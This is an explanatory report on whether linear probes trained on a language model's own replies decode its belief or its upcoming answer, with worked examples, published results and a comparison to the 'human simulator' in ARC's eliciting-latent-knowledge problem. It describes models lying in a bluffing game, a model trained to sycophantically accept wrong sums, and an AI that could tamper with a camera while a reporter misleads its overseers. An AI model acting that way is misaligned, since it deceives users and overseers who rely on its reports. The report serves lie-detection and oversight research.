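# Probes that decode a model's predicted answer instead of its underlying belief

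## What is a probe, and how do a model's own answers come to train it?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and estimates some property of whatever the network is processing. Researchers have often used probes to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, even when its written reply suggests otherwise. A probe has to learn from labelled examples, and the labels often come from the model's own replies. A probe trained this way may predict the model's next reply instead of what the model represents as true. This is a problem when the two differ, and people want these probes mainly for those cases.

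### Activations and linear probes

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, the vector at a given position takes in information from earlier positions. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to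 the text and repeats the process. A chatbot produces all its answers this way, including a one-word "Yes".

The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. An 80-layer model produces 1,600 of them for a 20-token question, and people who run the model on their own hardware can save any of them.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for networks that recognise images. They left the network alone, took the activations of each layer, and fitted a separate linear classifier to predict the category of the image. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take a reading without affecting what they measure. For a yes-or-no property, the usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

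$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is high for positive training examples and low for negative ones.

Alain and Bengio point out that later layers cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones; they can only put it into a more usable form. A successful probe therefore shows only that a property is easy to read off at that layer, not that the model uses it. Other properties may be just as easy to read off from the same vector, including the reply the model is about to give.

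Some truth probes are trained on labels from a benchmark rather than on the model's own answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) probed LLaMA-7B with 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. They took the model's activations at the last token of each pair, fitted probes on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The best probe classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They also reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probe and that of the model's generated answers, which they describe as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". Some of that gap may arise only because judging a ready-made answer is easier than composing one.

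A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so most of the literature instead reports AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a random positive item above a random negative one. For example, if two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups very well but in reverse order. This can happen when the probe tracks another property that is negatively correlated with the intended one on the test items.

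### Why researchers ask the model

This report distinguishes between truth, belief and answers. A statement is true if it matches the world, as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" does. A model's belief is what it represents as true and uses, regardless of what it writes, though philosophers disagree about what an internal state has to do to count as a belief. The model's answer is what it writes. A self-report is an answer to a question about whether something is true or whether the model's own earlier answer was right.

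Researchers can look up the truth and read a model's answer, but they have no direct record of its belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is a serious obstacle to testing lie detectors, because labelling a reply as a lie requires a claim about what the model believes. An atlas can show that the answer "Sydney" is false, but not whether the model lied or was mistaken. Smith and colleagues think that asking the model is often a good enough way to find out what it believes, provided that its replies stay consistent when the question is reworded. That is not enough when the model is keeping up a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that showing a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that they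 can catch in some other way.

### Labels, positions and filters

Researchers building a probe can use a model's self-reports as the training labels, as the place to read the activations, or as a filter on which items to keep.

Miao and Ungar (2026), for example, used self-reports as labels in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They fitted one linear probe to the confidence a model stated when asked how likely it was to answer a question correctly, and another to how often it answered correctly over repeated attempts. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation on held-out data, and the accuracy probe up to 55%. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, which Miao and Ungar take as evidence that the model represents its stated confidence separately from its chance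 of being right.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the two probes used activations from different prompts. When Miao and Ungar compared directions within a single prompt, using differences between average activations, the cosine similarity reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it also solved the problem. The relation between the two quantities therefore depends heavily on the prompt, but training on what the model says about itself clearly produces a different probe from training on how well it does. In *Reasoning Theater*, a study of written reasoning, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of label. They train probes to predict a model's eventual final answer and call what the probes decode a belief.

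Cooney and colleagues use the model's self-report only to choose where to take activations. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and train their probe on the activations at the token where it replies yes or no. The label is whether the earlier message was a lie, regardless of the reply, but the activations at that token also encode the reply.

The filter is the easiest of these uses to overlook. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam emails. They wanted to test the probes only on emails the model could classify correctly, so they asked it for a Yes or No on each one and computed the logit margin, its output score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". They kept a spam email only if the margin was above zero, and a legitimate one only if it was below. This is a sensible way to avoid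 penalizing the probe for what the model doesn't know. But the correct label and the model's answer then match on every remaining email, so a probe that follows either one could get a perfect AUROC on this set.

A margin just above zero also lets in guesses, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest a stricter threshold for future work. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) filter more strictly. They sample five replies to each question from the ordinary assistant and discard questions on which its replies disagree with the facts.

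One study can use self-reports in several of these roles. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, illustrates the method with a model that answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14 (the product is 196). In a separate turn, Lu asks the model whether it believes its answer is correct, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Lu uses that reply as a label and also uses the probability as a filter, dropping every item on which it falls between 0.3 and 0.7. The activations, however, come from the end of the original answer, before the model has seen the follow-up question.

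### One probe from start to finish

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 questions like "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer Yes or No", half with the right city and half with a wrong one. The researcher records a 1 when the model answers "Yes", as it does to the Canberra question, and a 0 when it answers "No".

Next, the researcher runs each of the 1,000 questions through the model and stores one activation vector per question, say from a middle layer at the last position of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. The researcher then fits w and b on 700 of the questions and keeps 300 for testing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the same 70/30 split and also takes activations from the final token, with prompts that ask whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is correct.

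Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the fit produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The new question "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" gives the activation (1.2, 0.4). The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.5, which σ turns into a score of 0.92. "Is Toronto the capital of Canada?" gives (−0.9, 0.6), for a sum of −1.9 and a score of 0.13.

The 0.92 estimates how likely the model is to reply "Yes", given activations like these. It doesn't directly measure how sure the model is that Ottawa is the capital, because the probe was trained only to match the model's recorded replies, which the researcher never checked against the facts. If the model had replied "Yes" to Sydney, the researcher would have labeled Sydney 1 in the training data. On ordinary geography questions, the model's confidence in an answer and its probability of replying "Yes" are the same number.

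### When the model says something else

Now suppose the model is playing a bluffing game in a quiz app and has been told to mislead its opponent. The opponent asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose also that the model still represents Canberra as the capital, uses this to work out which reply would mislead, and is about to say "No".

An answer-reading probe, whose score follows what the model is about to say, might output 0.05, while a belief-reading probe, whose score follows what the model represents as true, might output 0.95. Someone who mistakes the first kind for the second will conclude from the 0.05 that the model has its geography wrong, when it is actually lying.

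On yes-or-no questions, truth, belief and answer can agree or disagree in only four ways:

| Invented case | Truth | Belief | Answer | Answer-reading probe | Belief-reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, honest reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Sydney, honest mistake | No | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Canberra, bluff | Yes | Yes | No | Low | High |
| Sydney, bluff by a mistaken model | No | Yes | No | Low | High |

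Only the bluffs are disagreement cases, meaning items on which the two probes should give opposite scores. The honest mistake doesn't distinguish the probes, but it does show that neither tracks the truth. The mistaken bluffer tries to mislead but gives a true answer, so a researcher who grades the probes against an atlas would mark the answer-reading probe right and the belief-reading probe wrong.

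The beliefs in the table are stipulated, but experimenters have to infer what a model believes, and instructions to say something false may change those beliefs. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its replies were not lies. A prompt that told it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the quiz instructions worked like the first prompt, the model in the Canberra bluff would no longer believe that Canberra is the capital, and a low score would be correct for both probes.

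## Why can the training data not tell a belief from an upcoming answer?

If a model believes every answer it gives in the training set, the labels for its beliefs and the labels for its answers are the same ones and zeros. Training therefore produces the same probe whether a researcher calls the labels beliefs or answers.

### One column of labels, two names

Suppose one researcher labels the 700 training questions about capital cities with what the model believes, and another labels them with what the model is about to answer. The model is sincere on all 700, so the two sets of labels are identical. Running the same regression then gives both researchers the same w and b, even though one calls the result a belief probe and the other calls it an answer predictor.

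The 300 held-out questions can't show whether the probe decodes the model's belief or its upcoming answer. The model is sincere on those questions too, so every correct prediction matches both. A larger test set of the same kind would not help.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a probe trained where a model answers truthfully could learn to find either the correct answer or "what the model will output". Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between candidate labels "perfect aliasing", and studies it in a game where a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The competing label in that game is the answer the task prescribes, which differs from the model's actual answer only when the model makes a mistake. The same labels can therefore fit several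 descriptions, including "what is true" on easy factual questions.

The argument is about what a probe's score means. As Jayabahu notes, identical labels don't imply that the network stores belief and answer along two different directions, and the regression may well have a single best solution. The argument also doesn't establish which one a given probe reads. When the model lies, a probe trained on sincere answers might follow the belief, the answer or some blend of the two. The argument is compatible with every published truth probe reading belief, but it rules out agreement on sincere answers as evidence that they do.

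### Older warnings about probe accuracy

Researchers questioned what probes detect long before anyone used them as lie detectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels parts of speech accurately has found them in the activations or has just learned the task. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so every occurrence of "cat" might be labelled category 17. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising the words' labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

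On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but memorisation could account for much more of the second probe's accuracy.

This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but it doesn't separate beliefs from answers. If the belief labels and answer labels are identical, training on either set gives the same probe, with the same accuracy and selectivity. High selectivity is therefore equally compatible with the representation encoding the target property or another property that coincides with it on the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely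 encodes the target property.

Hewitt and Liang also found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely on the word's identity, which is easier to read there and helps to predict its part of speech. If so, a probe can predict one property accurately partly by reading another, and how much it does this depends on the layer.

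*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a test of whether models use what probes find, in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations. They found that removing a property that was easy to probe for sometimes did little harm to the model's predictions. Truth is a property of whole sentences, and Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

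Held-out accuracy can reveal little about what a probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful prompts on the model Gemma-3-4b-it reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen prompts from its own dataset, but only 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of malicious prompts. The paper argues that such probes learn surface patterns in the wording.

### What self-report labels do to the tie

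So far we have assumed that the model is always sincere. Suppose instead that it answers 1,000 questions, gives answers it doesn't believe to 50 of them, and the researcher uses all its answers as labels. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly would disagree with 50 labels and score 95%, while a probe that reads its upcoming answers perfectly would score 100%.

| Training labels | Perfect belief-reader | Perfect answer-reader |
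|---|---|---|
| The model's replies, all 1,000 items | 95% | 100% |
| The model's replies, 50 insincere items removed | 100% | 100% |
| The model's beliefs, all 1,000 items | 100% | 95% |

Logistic regression minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the recorded label. Unlike accuracy, this loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A belief-reader that always gives 0.99 to the label it picks has an average loss of about 0.24, while an equally confident answer-reader has a loss of 0.01. Lowering the belief-reader's confidence to 0.95, its best constant setting, only reduces its loss to about 0.20. If the activations allow both probes, the fit will move towards the answer-reader.

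Removing the 50 insincere items only makes the belief and the upcoming answer fit the labels equally well again. It also requires the researcher to know which replies were insincere, which is what the probe was supposed to detect.

The last row of the table would favour the belief-reader, but it requires a record of the model's beliefs. If the model knows all the answers, an answer key can serve as that record, because any probe that predicts the model's 50 lies is then marked wrong on them. This is one advantage of benchmark labels over self-reports, but only if the model sometimes lies in the training data.

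Training without labels does not obviously solve the problem. Some unsupervised methods look for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. A model's beliefs should have this property, but so should its upcoming answers, because a model that is about to answer "Yes" to a statement would normally answer "No" to its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) identifies classes of features that pass this consistency test without being knowledge, and shows that in practice these methods pick up whichever feature is prominent.

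### What breaks the tie

If the labels don't decide between belief and answer, the activations and the fitting method must. A small model with two features shows how. Let b be the belief and s the answer, each +1 for Yes and −1 for No, and let the activation be

$$h = a\,b\,u + c\,s\,v$$

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. The number a is the strength of the belief feature and c the strength of the answer feature.

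The simplest linear probe takes the average activation of the items labelled Yes and subtracts the average of those labelled No. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use this difference of means as an alternative to logistic regression. If b = s on every training item, each Yes item has the activation au + cv and each No item has −(au + cv), so the probe's weights are

$$w = 2(au + cv)$$

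The score of a new item is w · h. Because u and v are perpendicular, the cross terms vanish and leave

$$w \cdot h = 2(a^2 b + c^2 s)$$

When the model bluffs by answering No while believing Yes, b = +1 and s = −1, so the score is 2(a² − c²), which has the same sign as the stronger feature.

If a = 1 and c = 2, the answer is the stronger feature. The bluff scores 2(1 − 4) = −6, so the probe follows the answer. If a = 2 and c = 1, the bluff scores +6, so the probe follows the belief. On sincere items, both score +10 for Yes and −10 for No, so testing only those items can't distinguish the two probes.

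Intermediate cases exist as well. If a = c, the bluff scores zero, and the probe reads neither property on its own.

Logistic regression also finds the direction au + cv, as long as every training item is sincere. Marks and Tegmark note that when a straight boundary can separate the two groups, logistic regression converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In this model, that boundary is perpendicular to au + cv.

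Difference of means and logistic regression produce different probes once the training data includes insincere answers with self-report labels. If 5% of the answers of each kind are insincere, the average belief among items labelled "Yes" drops from 1 to 0.9, and the difference of means becomes 2(0.9au + cv). With a = 2 and c = 1, the bluff still scores +5.2, so this probe still follows the belief. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to v alone, the answer direction, because only the answer separates all the labels. In this noiseless model, one insincere item is enough to cause this change. Real activations are noisy and researchers usually add a penalty, so the change would be less abrupt.

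How "strong" a feature is also depends on its noise. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with two features that predicted the label, and amplified one of them. Deep nonlinear networks preferred the amplified feature, sometimes even when it was less reliable. Linear models showed little of this bias. Amplifying a feature in their data also amplified its random variation, and a linear classifier can compensate by giving that feature a smaller weight.

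The difference of means makes no such correction. Return to a = 1 and c = 2, and suppose the belief feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the answer feature with a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means still gives the bluff an average score of −6. Marks and Tegmark also describe a corrected version, equivalent to a classical method called linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts for how much the activations vary within each group. Here it divides each feature's contribution by its variance:

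$$2\left(\frac{1}{0.0625} - \frac{4}{1}\right) = 24$$

Both probes were trained on the same activations and labels, and both classify more than 99% of sincere items correctly, yet the corrected probe follows the belief and the uncorrected one follows the answer. The uncorrected probe follows whichever signal is larger in raw size, while the corrected probe follows whichever is larger relative to noise.

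Real models show something similar with other pairs of features. Marks and Tegmark plotted model activations for true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". True and false separated in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the larger LLaMA-2-70B. They suggest that some feature agrees with truth on one dataset and opposes it on the other, and that the direction of separation depends on whether this feature or truth itself is more prominent. A truth probe trained only on "larger than" statements could therefore work on "smaller than" statements in one model and give reversed answers in another.

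Labelled examples in which the belief and the upcoming answer differ would make it possible to separate the two. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this approach to separate truth from negation. Each fact appears as an affirmative and a negated statement, with a true and a false version of each. The paper computes one truth direction from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones. Their sum gives a general truth direction, and their difference gives a direction that depends on whether the statement is negated.

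The same arithmetic works for beliefs and answers. When items are labelled by belief, sincere ones give au + cv and insincere ones give au − cv. Adding the two cancels the answer term and leaves 2au. But to label the insincere items, the researcher needs to know what the model believes, and the model's self-reports are wrong on those items.

### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

A researcher who does have some disagreement cases can score an existing probe on them twice, once against the beliefs and once against the answers. On yes-or-no questions where belief and answer are always opposite, the second result follows from the first:

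$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{belief}}$$

This is because AUROC counts pairs. Each pair has one item where the model believes Yes and answers No, and another where it believes No and answers Yes. If the first scores higher, the pair counts as a success for belief and a failure for the answer. If the second scores higher, the reverse holds. A tie counts as half a success for each. Every pair contributes exactly one success in total across the two.

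Here are four such items:

| Probe score | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | Yes | No |

There are four ways to pair a belief-Yes item with a belief-No item. The belief-Yes item scores higher in only one pair (0.7 against 0.4), so the AUROC for belief is 0.25. The answer-Yes item scores higher in the other three, so the AUROC for the answer is 0.75.

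Jayabahu derives the identity for the true bit and the prescribed answer, and checks it on 751 combinations of experimental set-up and layer. The largest deviation was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The check could only have revealed a bug in the code, because the identity follows from the labels and holds for any probe, including a random one.

A probe with a belief AUROC of 0.05 still captures information about belief, because reversing its scores would raise that AUROC to 0.95. The same probe has an AUROC of 0.95 for the answer, so the low belief score isn't evidence that the model has lost or hidden what it knows. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, since the probe could be reading a blend of the two features or neither.

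The identity applies only to cases where the belief and the answer disagree, and mixing in sincere items can hide the problem. Suppose a probe reads the upcoming answer perfectly on the 1,000 questions from before, giving one score to every upcoming "Yes" and a lower one to every upcoming "No". If the 50 lies are spread evenly over both answers, the probe's AUROC for belief is 0.95 on the full set and 0 on the lies.

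### Why the answer is strong in late layers

The two-feature model leaves a and c open, but the way a language model works says something about c. The score each token gets after the last layer is a weighted sum of the normalised activation at the last position, so the logit margin between "Yes" and "No" is the difference between two such sums:

$$\text{margin} = (W_{\text{Yes}} - W_{\text{No}}) \cdot \text{LN}(h_L)$$

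Here h_L is the final activation, LN is the normalising step, and W_Yes and W_No are the weights the model uses for the two tokens. Apart from the normalisation, this expression is a linear probe for the upcoming answer that is already built into the model. The answer has to be readable from h_L or the model couldn't give it, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that a belief that differs from the answer is readable there too.

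In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) measured how the answer forms across the layers of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. They also applied the model's own output weights directly to the intermediate activations.

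They divide the layers into three phases, which average about 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. In the last phase, the layers' changes to the activations grow by up to ten times and concentrate on a few directions that line up with the output weights. When those weights were applied directly to the activations, the eventual token ranked first only 3–10% of the time in the middle phase, but 30–50% of the time in the last. Lad and colleagues, as summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), describe a final stage in which the model suppresses features irrelevant to the prediction. If a belief the model won't express counts as irrelevant, *a* could shrink while *c* grows.

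All this favours reading from earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues propose choosing the earliest layer whose AUROC, on held-out items of the same kind as the training data, exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, its excess is 0.48, and the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.956. The rule can be applied without cases where the belief and the answer differ, but without them it can't confirm that a probe on the chosen layer reads the belief. It relies on the answer generally becoming stronger in later layers.

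The middle layers also contain information about the answer. With their trained maps, Lombardo and colleagues recovered the eventual token as the top candidate for roughly a fifth to a third of positions at the first layer, and for about 56% by the middle phase. Those figures are for ordinary text, where the previous word often gives away the next one, so they probably overstate how early a model settles on "Yes" or "No" to a factual question. The answer can also affect a probe without lying along the output weights. When Jayabahu removed the direction that separates the two answer tokens and refitted the probe, the results hardly changed.

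Researchers can also read activations from a different position. Marks and Tegmark prompted LLaMA-2-13B to label a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then swapped in individual activations from a matching prompt about Toronto to see which ones changed the model's verdict. Three groups of activations mattered, located over the name of the city, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt. The last group directly encoded the prediction, since applying the model's output weights to it produced tokens like "true" and "TRUE".

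Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the group of hidden states over the full stop, and presented each statement on its own with no request for a verdict. The model is not about to say "true" or "false" at that position, which rules out the most direct alternative explanation, that the probe decodes an upcoming answer. The probe could still be decoding something else, such as how likely the sentence is. For statements like "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'nose'", truth correlated at 0.95 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, so a probe trained only on these might not separate the two. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89, which is why they also trained probes on statements together with their negations.

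## How close is the parallel to the human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem for AI systems that know things their trainers don't. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. It asks how to train such a system to answer questions honestly when its trainers can only check the easy answers. ARC worried that the system would become a "human simulator", which answers as a human would instead of reporting what it has worked out itself. An answer-reading probe resembles a human simulator because both can match every training label without reading what the system represents as true. But the probe's task is much easier, and this changes which remedies might work.

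### The vault and the diamond

ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner watches the vault through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does. The AI uses a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed series of actions. The AI considers many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

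Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would then show a safe diamond, just as it would if the machinery had stopped a thief. But to predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to represent the hack somehow. ARC wants to extract this latent knowledge.

The trainers therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

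Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. For simplicity, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, sets of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

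A direct translator works out the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a human would conclude from them. Both reporters answer "No" if a clumsy thief carries the diamond off in full view of the camera. If an expert thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator still answers "No", but the human simulator answers "Yes".

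If the human labels contain no mistakes, both reporters match all of them, but mistakes favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in 20. The human simulator reproduces the 20 mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator gives the true answers and is penalised for them. Christiano and colleagues say that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, trainers could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest a more forgiving loss, which penalises an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than some alternative. But they regard labelling mistakes as the lesser difficulty, because training could produce the human simulator even from perfect labels.

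### Two remedies and their counterexamples

One remedy in ARC's report relies on the order of the predictor's computation, which produces the predicted video last. A human simulator needs that video, but a direct translator needs only the diamond's location, which the predictor may compute earlier. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late parts of the computation.

In the counterexample, a thief first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has represented the hack, it has enough information to infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet enough to infer whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore save computation by answering "Yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training,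 the penalty favors it, and the reporter will fail to report the theft.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for other ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives counterexamples. One family is based on comparing two situations that look identical on video, one with the real diamond and one with a fake. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, but a direct translator doesn't. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

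A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Whenever the video left a human unsure what had happened, the reporter would pick one of the explanations the human considered possible. Its answers would vary between situations with the same video, but not according to where the diamond was.

ARC rejects a method if it can think of any coherent case, however unlikely, in which the method fails. The counterexamples therefore show that these remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training tends to produce human simulators.

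### From reporters to probes

In the probe problem, a language model takes the place of the predictor and also of the human who writes the labels:

| The vault | A probe trained on self-reports |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Language model |
| Reporter | Probe |
| Human labels | The model's own replies |
| The human who wrote them | The model as speaker |
| Direct translator | Belief-reading probe |
| Human simulator | Answer-reading probe |
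| A theft that people can't detect | A reply the model doesn't believe |

The argument about labelling mistakes also applies here, with insincere replies taking the place of the fooled labellers' mistakes. Insincere replies are harder to remove, though. Human labellers can take more care or skip videos that confuse them, but a model that is lying about a topic has no reason to flag the replies it doesn't believe. Those could be most of its replies on that topic.

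The two also err for different reasons. A human simulator gives wrong answers because people lack information that the predictor has. A model producing an answer has access to everything it represents, and an answer-reading probe misses the model's belief only because the answer differs from it.

### A linear probe can't simulate anyone

A human simulator needs a model of how people think, and it has to run that model to answer even one question. Christiano and colleagues hoped to discourage human simulators by penalising complicated reporters. A direct translator only has to specify what a few human concepts correspond to in the predictor, which sounds simpler than specifying everything a human knows about how those concepts relate.

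The counterexample is a predictor so detailed that translating its state is harder than simulating a human. The example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people in this world see only larger objects that move or flicker. A direct translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object, so doubling the number of cells in the patterns doubles what it must store. A human simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly than the patterns. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is therefore simpler than the direct translator.

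An answer-reading probe doesn't need to do this extra work, because the language model computes its answer anyway. If the activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant whether it reads the belief or the answer, so limiting the probe's size can't favour the belief. A penalty on large weights could even favour the answer, because the answer is often a strong feature in late layers, and a probe can get the same score from a stronger feature with smaller weights.

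The penalty on late computation applies better to probes, where it amounts to reading from early layers, as in the rule that Mallen and colleagues proposed. But the counterexample of the thief who hacks the camera first applies too. Suppose a prompt begins "Reply Yes to the next question" and then asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model can represent its reply before it has processed anything about Sydney, so an early reading would favour the model's predicted answer over its belief.

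*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on ARC's report, argues that many readers misunderstand the human simulator. It says the problem is that the reporter learns to work out answers itself from the predictor's input instead of looking them up in the predictor, not that the reporter is trying to look good to people. Such a reporter could answer the questions in its training data but be unable to answer harder ones.

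A linear probe can't fail in that way because it only computes one weighted sum. It can't draw conclusions from a video or work out what a labeller would think. If its score follows a human's opinion, the network must already represent that opinion, or something correlated with it, in a form the probe can read.

ARC's report discusses this possibility only in an appendix. A predictor that models a world with people in it probably needs a good model of people, which a reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside because, even if the reuse were blocked, a powerful reporter could still simulate people on its own. A linear probe can't do that, so it could act as a human simulator only by reusing the predictor's model of people.

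The probe problem looks more tractable than the general one because the researcher has to choose among features that the network already contains. Christiano and colleagues consider a single neuron that stands for "human thinks there is a diamond", which someone might mistake for one that stands for the diamond itself. They think researchers might be able to rule it out by examining its connections to other neurons. They consider the problem hard when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state. In such cases, a linear probe may fail to find the concept at all.

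### When the answer is what people want to hear

The model's answer is distinct from a human's opinion, but training can make the two match. If people reward replies that seem right to them, a model can earn reward by predicting what they will accept. A probe that predicts such a model's replies will also predict the opinions of the people the model talks to.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, built a small version of this situation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one-digit addition problems with a user's proposed answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting one. They varied s between 0.5 and 1.5 to represent evaluators who were more or less easily swayed. When s was 1.5, agreeing that 3 + 4 = 8 earned a higher reward than correcting the user.

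After ordinary training with this reward, the model did about as badly as before. Its false-positive rate went from 47.4% to 47.9% and its accuracy from 52.6% to 51.5%. Harris and colleagues then trained other copies with a label in each prompt that described how suggestible the evaluator was, and tested them with a label for a strict evaluator. The average false-positive rate fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%, though three of the nine runs stayed sycophantic. The successful runs suggest that the model could check the sums even in a setting where it usually went along with the user.

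How close the parallel is depends on why the model's answer differs from its belief. Suppose a researcher trained a probe on the verdicts of a model that always agrees with the user. The labels would fit "the model will say this is correct" and "the user thinks this is correct" equally well, so the human simulator would closely match the answer-reading probe, provided the network represents the user's opinion. The match is poor in the bluffing game about capital cities, because the model answers "No" after being instructed to mislead, and the opponent may have no opinion about Canberra.

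### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposes Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model knows without using human labels or the model's replies. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that satisfies logical properties of truth, such as a statement and its negation having opposite truth values.

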